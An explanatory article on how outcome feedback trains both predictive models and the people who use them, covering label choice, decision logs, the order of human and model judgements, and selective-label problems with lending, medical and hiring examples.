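# Training AI models and human decision-makers on the same outcomes

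## How outcomes train a model and the people who use it

Many organisations make decisions with the help of a predictive model, a statistical program that uses past cases to estimate how likely an event is in a new case. Banks use these models to predict whether a borrower will default, hospitals to predict whether a patient will deteriorate, and employers to predict whether an applicant will do well in the job. Often a person still makes the decision. The score is the model's prediction for one case, as shown to that person. Unaided judgement is what the person decides or predicts without the score, and the assisted decision is what they decide after seeing it.

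Some time after a decision, the organisation finds out what happened and can use the outcome in two ways. It can record the outcome as a label, which is the answer the model has to predict, and retrain the model by fitting it again on newer cases. It can also tell the person who made the decision. Both are forms of outcome feedback, which means telling a learner, human or machine, what happened after a decision. The two uses affect each other because the model's score changes what people decide, and their decisions determine which outcomes the model can later learn from.

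### One loan application

Suppose a bakery asks a lender for a one-year loan. The lender has the bakery's accounts and knows how long it has traded and that it paid suppliers late twice in the past year. The model uses these facts to compute a 30% chance of default. Before looking at that score, the loan officer telephones the owner, hears that a broken oven caused both late payments, and puts the risk at 10%. She then opens the score, raises her estimate to 20% and approves the loan, since the lender accepts risks below 25%. Nine months later the bakery stops paying.

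Real lenders divide the work in a similar way. Liu studied more than 30,000 loan contracts from a large Chinese small-business lender, where officers had "hard" information such as accounting reports and gathered "soft" information by telephone. *The Value of Man in AI Man* describes another small-business lender, whose officers make the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The organisation chooses how much discretion its officers have. Costello, Down and Mehta varied this discretion in a randomised experiment with 428 lenders. Some could adjust a machine-generated credit score, while the others relied mainly on the unadjusted score.

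The bakery's default is now feedback for both the model and the loan officer. In the model's data, it becomes one row with a prediction of 0.30 and a label of 1 (a repaid loan is labeled 0). The lesson for the officer is less clear. Her first estimate was 10% and the model's score was 30%, so the score was closer, but one default refutes neither figure, because one in ten loans with a true risk of 10% will also default.

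### How the model learns

A model of this kind has a weight for each fact about the borrower. To fit it, a program adjusts the weights until the average error between predictions and labels is as small as possible. One common measure of that error is the Brier score:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of cases, *p* is the predicted probability for a case, and *y* is that case's label. In an example with the bakery and two other borrowers, the program tries adding ten percentage points of risk for each late payment.

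| Borrower | Late payments | Label | Old prediction | Squared error | New prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Garage | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Florist | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.180 | | 0.117 |

The prediction for the garage gets worse, but the one for the bakery improves by more, so the average error falls. It keeps falling until the program has added 24 points per late payment, which puts the bakery at 78%, the garage at 44% and the average error at 0.084. Beyond that, the garage's error grows by more than the bakery's shrinks. With only three cases, this example is greatly simplified. A real lender fits its model to thousands of loans, so a single loan like the bakery's hardly changes a weight.

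Many programs instead minimise the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) classes both measures as "strictly proper", meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected result. That guarantee concerns the labels the lender supplies. The calculation does not include why the bakery defaulted, why the lender made the loan, or which applicants are missing from the table.

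### How the person learns

The officer has no formula, but she too can change how she weighs evidence. After the default, she may give more weight to late payments or less to what owners tell her on the telephone. She can also change how much she trusts the score. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides a person's work with an AI adviser into three stages: the person makes an independent decision, revises it after seeing the advice, and updates their trust after learning whether the decision and the advice were right.

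Changing how much weight the officer gives a cue has a different effect from changing how much she trusts the score. If she learns what two late payments mean, her unaided judgement improves, and she will do better even when the system is down. If she learns only to rely on the score, her assisted decisions may improve while her unaided judgement stays the same. A lender that stores only the final decision cannot tell which change happened.

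Trust, at least, seems to depend heavily on whether people find out the true answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. Over four conversations, the share of disagreements won by the always-right chatbot rose from 80% to 95%, while the always-wrong chatbot's share fell from 56% to 35%. People who never learned the answers followed the always-wrong chatbot 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Even with feedback, the chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still won 61% of the time on a fifth question, chosen because the student was unsure of it. The sizes of these effects may not carry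 over to loan officers reading a percentage, whose task is very different from arguing with a chatbot about physics puzzles.

Most research on people working with AI leaves out this kind of learning. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined 74 studies that compared people with AI advice against people alone and AI alone. Only 10 gave any participants outcome feedback. Measured against the better of the person or AI alone, the combination did somewhat better when participants had feedback than when they didn't, by 0.34 standard deviations (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the gap, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

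### Calibration and discrimination

To tell whether either learner has improved, a lender needs to assess calibration and discrimination separately. Predictions are well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 borrowers with a score of 20% default. Discrimination is how well the scores rank borrowers who default above those who repay. It is usually measured by the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer in which the defaulter has the higher score, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no ranking ability and 1 means a perfect ranking.

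A score can have one quality without the other. Suppose that ten borrowers take loans and two of them default.

| | The two defaulters | The eight repayers | Average prediction | Actual default rate | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Score B | 90% | 60% | 66% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.29 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, so a lender could use it to set aside the right amount of money for losses, but not to choose between applicants. Score B ranks all sixteen pairs correctly, so a lender with money for eight loans would pick exactly the eight borrowers who repay. But a lender that used B and refused everyone above 25% would make no loans. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, and here it is better for A. B's fault is easier to repair, though, because a simple rescaling can bring its percentages down to the observed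 rates, while no rescaling of A will produce a ranking.

Van Calster and colleagues found this gap when they evaluated ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC was a high 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. They also point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but steer even women at extreme risk away from advanced surgery. Developers often leave calibration out of their reports. A review cited in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) found that reports gave a discrimination measure for 63% of models and a calibration measure for 36%.

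Both measures work equally well on people. If the officer writes down a probability before she sees the score, the lender can compute her calibration and AUC from the same loans it uses for the model.

### Four influences

The model and the person both learn from outcomes, and each also influences the other. Outcomes affect the model through labels and retraining, and they affect the person through feedback. The model influences the person through its score, which is why the officer moved from 10% to 20%. The person influences the model through the actions she takes and the labels she records.

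How much the model influences a person's decisions depends partly on what the organisation asks of its staff. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

The person's influence on the model is the easiest to overlook because it works through the data. If the officer had followed the score, the lender would have refused the bakery and the model would have one fewer label. If she had approved half the amount, the bakery might have managed the repayments, and the label would be 0. She may also assign the label herself, if she is the one who decides whether a borrower two payments behind counts as a default.

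*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates what this can do over time to a recommender system, a program that chooses what to show users. Each decision to recommend an item raised the probability of a positive outcome by 20%, and each decision against lowered it by 20%. The model started without bias, but retraining fitted it to the altered outcomes, and its predictions drifted from users' actual interests, to about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. After roughly 10,000 steps, further retraining no longer changed the predictions. The simulated system acted on its predictions with no person in between. A loan officer who sometimes overrules a model's score could weaken such a drift, or add to it if she shares the model's mistakes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) concludes that feedback loops can perpetuate,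 reinforce or even reduce a model's biases.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Whether people learn from experience depends on the feedback they get. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" when feedback is prompt, accurate and complete, and "wicked" when it is missing, late or misleading. In *Educar la intuición* (Hogarth, 2003), his example of a kind environment is that of a weather forecaster, who makes a forecast every day and soon learns whether it was right. Her forecast doesn't affect the weather, so it cannot distort the evidence she checks it against. Hogarth contrasts her with an emergency room doctor, who sees how patients respond in the first hours but rarely hears what happens to them later. The doctor's treatment also changes the outcomes he might learn from.

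Managers appear to fall somewhere between the two. Hogarth texted 24 executives at random moments and asked about their latest decision. They had received or expected feedback on about 65% of decisions, and roughly a third of that feedback took a week or more to arrive. The executives were a small convenience sample, and Hogarth doubted that they were representative.

A wicked environment can leave people worse off than ignorant, because some feedback only raises their confidence in a false belief (Hogarth, 2002, *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*). *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives the extreme example of an early twentieth-century New York physician who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next.

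Hogarth and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the setting in which a person learns and the setting in which they apply the lesson. In their example, a personnel manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test, and so never sees how the others would have performed. Hiring more people under the same rule does not help, because the gap is systematic, not random. Their argument concerns human intuition, but it applies equally to a model that an employer trains on the records of the people it hired.

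Lenders lack the forecaster's advantages in three ways. First, they never observe some outcomes. A lender that refuses the bakery never learns whether it would have repaid, a problem that researchers call selective labels. Second, their decisions change some outcomes. A lender that halves a loan because of a high score may prevent the default that the score predicted, which is confounding by intervention. Third, many outcomes come late. The full result of a five-year loan arrives after five years, when the lender has already approved thousands of others using the same model and the same officers' judgement.

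## Choosing the outcome and recording each decision

A lender can correct for missing, altered or late outcomes only if its records show which outcomes those are. Before retraining a model or giving an officer feedback, the lender therefore has to decide what counts as the outcome, what to record about each decision, and whether the officer gives her own estimate before or after seeing the score.

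### Choosing the label

The label should be the event the organisation wants to predict. That event is often slow or expensive to observe, so developers use something already in the database instead. This may be a past decision or a proxy, which is a quantity that tends to correlate with the true outcome and is easier to measure.

| | True outcome | Past decision | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The patient had the disease | A doctor diagnosed it | Money spent on the patient's care |
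| Lending | The borrower defaulted | An officer refused the loan | Late payments in the first three months |
| Hiring | The employee did the job well | A manager hired the applicant | A supervisor's rating |

A model trained on past decisions predicts what people will decide. If doctors tend to miss a disease in younger patients, a model that fits their diagnoses perfectly will miss it too, and repeated retraining can make the error permanent. Feedback based on the same diagnoses would mark a doctor wrong for spotting the disease.

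Sometimes the judgement of an expert panel is the best outcome available. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs, and counted a finding as present when at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 experts had reported it. Agreement within the panel was weak, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44 (1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance). An organisation that relies on a panel should store the individual votes so it can later set aside the contested cases.

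A well-known failure of a proxy comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Health systems used the predictions to help choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

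The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This health gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing the health gap would have raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

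More data of the same kind would not have helped, since the model already predicted its label accurately. To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
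|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models predicted the others' labels reasonably well, so ordinary accuracy checks would have given little warning. The doctors also corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

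The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index of cost and health cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues then began working with the manufacturer, unpaid, on a health-based predictor for a future version.

Any organisation can run a similar check before it adopts a proxy. It can measure the outcome it cares about as directly as possible in a sample of cases, then compare groups that have the same score. If one group is sicker, or defaults more often, the proxy is misleading for that group.

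The final definition should be written down and should specify the event, the time limit and the source of the data. The bakery's lender might define default as any instalment 90 days overdue. The officer then no longer decides for herself whether a borrower two payments behind has defaulted.

### Goals that the label leaves out

Even a true outcome measures only part of what a decision is meant to achieve. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), built a model for judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. The model's label was whether a released defendant missed a court date or was rearrested, so a forgotten hearing counted the same as an arrest for a violent crime. A judge may detain someone with a low risk score for fear of a rare but serious offence, or release someone with a high score because he is the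 only parent at home. Both decisions look like poor predictions of risk if they are judged only by the label. Economists call this omitted-payoff bias.

Overrides are hard to interpret. Green and Chen point out that judges in Kentucky and Virginia often rejected a model's recommendation to release. We cannot tell from the number of rejections whether those judges misjudged the risk or gave weight to something else.

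The practical solution is to ask decision-makers for a prediction and a decision separately. For example, the loan officer might have put the bakery's risk at 28%, above the lender's limit of 25%, but approved the loan because the lender had promised to support shops in that town. The lender can test her prediction against repayment records. Her approval also reflects the promise, so feedback that treats it as an error would teach her to abandon a goal her employer shares. She has to name the goal when she decides, because an unnamed goal could excuse any bad loan. If the same goal keeps coming up, the lender can measure it and include it in the label, much as the health index combined illness with cost.

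### The decision log

Here is a full record for the bakery, with dates added.

| Field | Entry | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 10% risk, approve (3 March 2025, 10:42) | How good is the officer without the score? |
| Score, model version and display | 30%, version 4, red warning (10:43) | What did she see, and how good was that version? |
| Assisted decision | 20% risk, approve (10:47) | Did the score improve her judgement? |
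| Reason for departing from the score | Owner says a broken oven caused both late payments | Did she know something the model lacked, or have another goal? |
| Action taken | Full amount paid out on 5 March 2025 for 12 months | Could the action have changed the outcome? |
| Could the outcome be seen? | Yes, the lender made the loan | Which kinds of case are missing from the labels? |
| Outcome | Default on the instalment due 5 December 2025 | What should the model and the officer learn from? |
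| Date the outcome became known | 5 March 2026 | How long must the lender wait before it judges recent loans? |

The first three fields together show how far the score moved her. Green and Chen measure this influence as

$$I = \frac{p - b}{r - b}$$

where *b* is the unaided estimate, *r* the score and *p* the assisted estimate. For the bakery, *I* is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.5, so the officer gave the score and her own view equal weight. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the score and 1 that she adopted it. Green and Chen leave out cases in which *b* and *r* are less than five percentage points apart, because dividing by a tiny gap produces wild values.

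Without the first field, the lender could not tell whether an officer had moved from 10% to 20% or had thought 20% all along. For yes-or-no decisions, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies reliance by comparing the first decision, the advice and the final decision. It excludes every case in which the first decision matched the advice, because the person may have relied on the advice or simply reached the same conclusion. Under that scheme, the bakery loan is "incorrect self-reliance", because the officer's first decision was wrong, the advice was right, and she kept to her decision. Probabilities preserve more information, because they show that she moved halfway towards the score without changing her decision.

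Where asking for a probability is impractical, a confidence rating can partly replace it. The experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) collected ratings on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. Confidence helps explain why people reject a score. In 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI system, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75).

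The form should also let officers answer "I don't know" before the score appears, because an officer who sees the score first may never record that she was unsure. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered the share of answers in which people withheld judgement by about 30 percentage points, whether the stakes were low or high.

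Storing the score means storing what the screen displayed. Fogliato and colleagues' system put a red triangle beside any finding the AI gave at least 60% confidence. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 48% of the findings just above that line (60–65%) but only 20% of those just below it (55–59%). The small difference in confidence is unlikely to explain that gap. The version number matters because a retrained model might give the bakery 22%, and the lender would then compare the officer's decision with a score she never saw.

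Some courts treat the score as the default and require judges to justify any departure from it. This gives the court a record of their reasons, but it also makes agreeing with the score easier than disagreeing. A lender can reduce this pressure by also asking loan officers for a short reason in a random sample of the cases where they agree. A few fixed choices, such as new information, an error in the data or another goal, make the answers easy to count, and a line of free text records reasons that don't fit them. The officer must write her reason before the outcome is known, because knowing it will influence what she writes.

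For a refused applicant, the outcome field is left empty, and the field above it, which records whether the outcome has been observed, is marked "no". Entering 0 for the outcome, meaning no default, would teach the model that refused applicants repay. If a loan is still running, the field above is marked "not yet".

### Judgement first or score first

To record an officer's unaided judgement, the lender has to ask for her estimate before showing her the model's score. Once she has seen the model's 30%, the lender can no longer learn that she would have said 10% on her own. It is less certain that asking in this order also leads to better decisions.

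The clearest support comes from Green and Chen's experiment with members of the public. In the lending part, participants each estimated the default risk of 40 loans. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.243 with no model, 0.198 when they saw the model's risk score at once, and 0.187 when they made their own estimate first and revised it after seeing the model's. Predictions about pretrial release improved in the same way. Participants also rated Black defendants as riskier than White defendants, relative to the model's scores, by 2.3 percentage points when they saw the score at once and by 0.6 points when they judged first.

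Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, found a larger benefit. Their 130 participants tried two well-known brain teasers. Average accuracy was 33% without help, 49% with ChatGPT available at once and 67% when people could answer first. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and people in the answer-first group consulted it about twice as often. The result therefore shows that they made more use of correct advice, but doesn't show that they would catch mistakes.

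In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict which university students would drop out, and gave them advice that was wrong in 4 of 15 cases. Making their own prediction before seeing the advice led people to accept more of the wrong advice. These participants were not professionals either, and some were unfamiliar with the task.

Among professionals, the order has made little difference to overall accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 before or after making their own assessment. The doctors who consulted it first scored 85% and the others 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval for the gap, −1.7 to 7.6 points). But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16).

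Fogliato and colleagues found overall accuracies of 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately and 90% for those who judged first. On the less ambiguous findings, radiologists who saw the results immediately were more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With only 19 radiologists, the second difference may well be noise. But the pattern makes sense, because people who follow advice more closely benefit more from good advice and are hurt more by bad advice.

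Judging first does not always make people more independent. Fogliato's radiologists revised only about 5% of their diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, but *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians who made their own diagnosis first ended up closer to the AI than those who worked alongside it. Both groups had similar gains in accuracy. That comparison involved eleven physicians, and all three residents were in the group that worked alongside the AI, so differences in experience could account for some of the result.

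Asking for the judgement first adds little time. Everett's doctors took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. Fogliato's radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. Time pressure may be a reason to ask for the judgement first, because *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI advice influenced assessments of pathology images more strongly under time pressure.

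Asking officers to judge each case unaided first has small and inconsistent effects on accuracy, so the main reason to do it is the record it leaves. Without that record, a lender cannot later test whether its officers have improved. If the lender cannot spare the extra minute on every case, it can ask for an unaided judgement in a random fifth of them. The system should choose those cases, and the first judgement should be required rather than optional as it was in *Thinking Twice*, because officers given the choice might skip the hard cases.

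Even then, the officer's entry is unaided only in the sense that she has not yet seen the score for this case. It may differ from what she would have thought if she had never used the model. In Green and Chen's lending task, people who made a first estimate before seeing each score had a Brier score of 0.201 on those estimates, far better than the 0.243 of people who never saw a score. They had apparently learned from the scores on earlier loans.

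The person's judgement can also influence an adviser that is a language model and reads what the person has typed. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. Its list still included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases where it had received them, compared with 3% where it had not. Such a system should produce and store its prediction before it receives the person's judgement, and reveal the prediction only afterwards.

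## Outcomes that are never observed

A lender can use a decision log to see which outcomes are missing, but not to recover them. This problem, known as selective labels, arises wherever the outcome is observed after one decision but not after the alternative. A court learns whether a defendant skips his hearing only if the judge releases him, and a hospital gets a definite diagnosis only for the patients it tests.

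### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose 1,000 businesses apply for loans. The lender approves 600 and refuses 400, and 60 of the 600 borrowers default. The table shows two scenarios that fit these facts.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who default | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 48 of 400 (12%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
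| All applicants | 108 of 1,000 (10.8%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) |

The lender's files contain only the top row, which is the same in both worlds. Its refusals make good sense in world B but achieve almost nothing in world A, because the refused businesses there are barely riskier than the approved ones and their average risk is well below the lender's 25% limit.

The lender could find out which world it is in by approving 20 of the 400 at random. It should expect about 2 defaults in world A and 8 in world B. The counts could vary by chance, but five or more defaults would occur about 95% of the time in world B and only 8% of the time in world A. Twenty loans are therefore enough to distinguish these two worlds, although they give only a rough estimate of the default rate. To measure a rate near 12% to within five percentage points, the lender would need about 160 loans.

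A model retrained on the 600 approved loans has to extrapolate to the 400 refused applicants. If the lender also tests the model on approved loans, its calibration and AUC can both look excellent even when its scores for refused applicants are badly wrong.

Selection can also distort what the model learns about the cases in its training data. Suppose 100 applicants have each paid suppliers late twice. Twenty had a harmless reason, such as a broken oven, and have a 10% risk of default. The other 80 had no such reason and have a 40% risk. The loan officer phones all 100 and approves only the 20. Two of them default, so the model learns to predict a 10% risk for applicants with two late payments, but the risk across all 100 is 34%. If the lender later stops making the calls and relies on the model, it will approve all 100 and see about 34 defaults.

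### Why confidence survives poor judgement

Missing outcomes mislead people too. In 1978, Hogarth and his fellow psychologist Hillel Einhorn asked why people remain confident in judgements that research had repeatedly found to be poor. They studied cases where a person uses a judgement to choose between actions, then assesses the judgement by the outcome. These cases fall into four groups, depending on whether the person accepted or rejected a candidate and whether the candidate was suitable.

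Suppose a manager has 100 applicants, 70 of whom could do the job, and she hires 30. Her interviews don't help her identify who could do it, so she is in effect hiring at random.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 21 (she sees this) | 9 (she sees this) |
| Rejected | 49 (never seen) | 21 (never seen) |

Seven in ten of her hires succeed, but in the bottom row, 49 of 70 applicants, also seven in ten, would have succeeded. The interviews are therefore worthless, but her success rate looks like skill unless she can compare the two rates.

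Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, name three things besides good judgement that can produce a high success rate. The first is the base rate, the share of all applicants who are suitable, which explains the manager's whole result here. The second is the selection ratio, the share of applicants she accepts, because someone with even slight skill can raise her success rate by hiring fewer people. The third is the effect of the action itself. If training turned five of the nine unsuitable recruits into good employees, her success rate would rise to 87% with no improvement in her judgement. In their formal model, people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgement, and stay overconfident, under a wide range of conditions. People also tend to overlook events that did not happen and seldom look for evidence against their beliefs, so the empty bottom row may not trouble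 them.

In rare cases, an outside event reveals these missing outcomes. Late in the 1979 admissions season, a new law required a University of Texas medical school in Houston to admit 50 more students. The school took applicants it had already rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. *Belief in the unstructured interview* reports that by the end of medical training and one postgraduate year, these students did not differ meaningfully from those accepted at first in drop-out, academic performance, clinical performance or honours. Without the law, the school would have seen only how well its chosen students did, and could easily have credited the interviews.

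Someone who interprets every observed outcome carefully can still form biased beliefs if past results determine what she tries next. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) gives the example of a firm that hires fewer people from universities whose graduates have disappointed it. Suppose graduates of one university score either 40 or 60 at work, with equal probability, so the true average is 50. Many employers hire one graduate each. Those whose recruit scores 40 stop hiring there and continue to believe that the average is 40. The others hire a second graduate, which leaves their average at 50 or 60. Although each employer correctly averages the scores it has seen, the average belief across all employers is 47.5.

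The bias is towards pessimism because a lender only sees whether the applicants it accepts repay. A lender that trusts florists too much will lend to them and discover its mistake, but one that trusts them too little will refuse them and keep its false belief. This applies to a retrained model as much as to a loan officer, since *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that simple averaging and Bayesian updating both produce the bias.

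### What people learn from partial feedback

Laboratory experiments are more encouraging about how people cope with missing outcomes. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin and colleagues, 2007) compared people's decisions after selective and complete feedback and found that selective feedback did not impair performance. The proposed explanation is that people use their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they don't see. For example, a manager who rejects an applicant may remember him as unsuitable even though she never found out whether he was.

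Filling in outcomes this way could also create a bias. In *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a decision-maker who rates each case and says yes above a cut-off. In hiring terms, half of the applicants are suitable, and their ratings average one point higher than those of the unsuitable half, with a standard deviation of one point in each group. After each mistake, the manager moves her cut-off towards the misjudged applicant's rating, so bad hires raise it and wrongly rejected applicants lower it. When she saw the outcome for every applicant, the cut-off settled near its best value of 0.5. When she saw outcomes only for the people she hired and assumed that every rejection was right, nothing lowered the cut-off and it rose too far. When she assumed that every rejection was wrong, the cut-off fell too far.

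Two later sets of experiments found signs of this bias in real people. In *Living and Learning* (2012), participants played a recruitment officer, and some began with false beliefs about applicants. When the task was to achieve high performance, they hired few people and kept their false beliefs, because the small sample they had chosen seemed to confirm them. When the task emphasised learning, participants hired more people and revised their beliefs. Participants also assumed that the applicants they rejected were unsuitable and treated this assumption as feedback, and those who hired fewer people came to think that suitable applicants were rare.

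In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) varied the base rate. After 300 learning trials, people who had received feedback only when they said yes performed almost as well as people who had received it every time. But they said yes less often than the full-feedback group when the base rate was 50% or 80%. When it was 20%, they reached about the same acceptance rate, though more slowly.

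These results conflict less than they seem to, because a cut-off can be clearly wrong without lowering accuracy much. In Ghaffarzadegan's set-up, the best cut-off is 0.5, which accepts half of all applicants and produces 69% correct decisions. Raising it to 1.0 lowers accuracy only to 67%, but acceptance falls to 33%. An experimenter would therefore find much more harm by measuring acceptance rates or beliefs than by measuring accuracy. The base rate also matters. If only one applicant in five is suitable, assuming that a rejected applicant was unsuitable will usually be correct, which fits what Stewart and colleagues found.

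People may also differ in how they deal with missing outcomes. Some seem to judge a new applicant by similarity to applicants they remember, and to fill in the missing outcomes with imagined failures. Psychologists describe this with an exemplar model. Others behave more like Bayesian statisticians, accounting for how the sample came about. In three experiments, each model fitted nearly the same proportion of participants. People tended to use the same approach across tasks, but leaned towards the exemplar approach when they were less certain how the task worked.

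A loan officer is probably worse placed than these participants. She does not receive hundreds of outcomes in an hour, and she may not reliably know the base rate needed to fill the gaps. It would be unwise to count on her to correct for the missing cases by herself.

### Granting some cases at random

Exploration is the most direct remedy because it turns missing outcomes into observed ones. It mainly requires that every kind of applicant the lender wants to learn about has some chance of approval. If the lender chooses whom to approve at random and records each applicant's chance, it doesn't need to know why its officers refused anyone.

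The cost depends on which world the lender is in. Suppose each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default loses $3,000, so that lending breaks even at a default risk of 25%. In world A, the 20 random loans would earn an expected $10,400, and the lender would learn that it had lost almost $200,000 in profit by refusing the other 380 applicants. In world B, the random loans would lose $12,000. The lender can't know in advance which world it is in. Einhorn and Hogarth described a similar dilemma for a waiter, who would have to risk some tips to learn whether he can spot generous customers.

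Defaulting can also hurt the borrower, who may lose her business or her good credit. Exploration is even harder to justify when it could harm people who never agreed to it, as when a court considers releasing a defendant it believes is violent. A lender can reduce the danger by excluding applicants whose risk of default is above some level, say 50%, but then it won't learn whether they would have repaid.

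A lender that approves some loans at random has to give a chance to the applicants it would otherwise refuse. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) analyses the same problem in an AI system where a predictive gate chooses which possible actions to carry out and learns only from those. The gate never runs an action it scores too low, so that score never improves. Choosing more randomly among the approved actions does not help, because actions below the cut-off still have zero probability of running. The remedy is to guarantee every candidate action a minimum probability. Similarly, a lender that randomises only among applicants with scores between 15% and 25% would never learn how the applicants it refuses outside that range would have repaid.

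Both the officer and the model can learn from exploratory loans. If she records her own estimate for each of the 20 and later learns what happened, she gets feedback on the row of the table whose outcomes she normally never sees.

### Weighting the cases that are visible

A lender can also make the observed cases stand in for similar ones that it did not observe. Each approved case counts in training as

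$$w = \frac{1}{e(x)}$$

where *e(x)* is the probability that the lender approves an applicant with recorded facts *x*. Each of the 20 exploratory loans had a 5% chance of selection, so it counts as 20 cases. If three of them default, the lender estimates 60 defaults among the 400 refused applicants and 120 among all 1,000. A fourth default would raise the estimate for the refused group from 60 to 80. Small probabilities therefore make the results unstable.

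When officers choose the cases instead, weighting needs stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two. The first is that labels are missing at random given the recorded facts, meaning that applicants with the same record have the same risk whether or not the officer approved them. The second is overlap, meaning that the lender approves some applicants and refuses others at every combination of recorded facts. If the officer saw information that the model lacks, the data generally give only a range of possible answers.

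The late-payments example shows what happens when the first assumption fails. The officer approved 20 of 100 applicants with the same recorded history, so each approved applicant would receive a weight of five. The weighted data would contain ten defaults among 100 applicants, so the estimated default rate would still be 10%, while the true rate is 34%. The weights cannot correct for what the officer heard on the telephone unless the decision log records her reason and the lender uses it.

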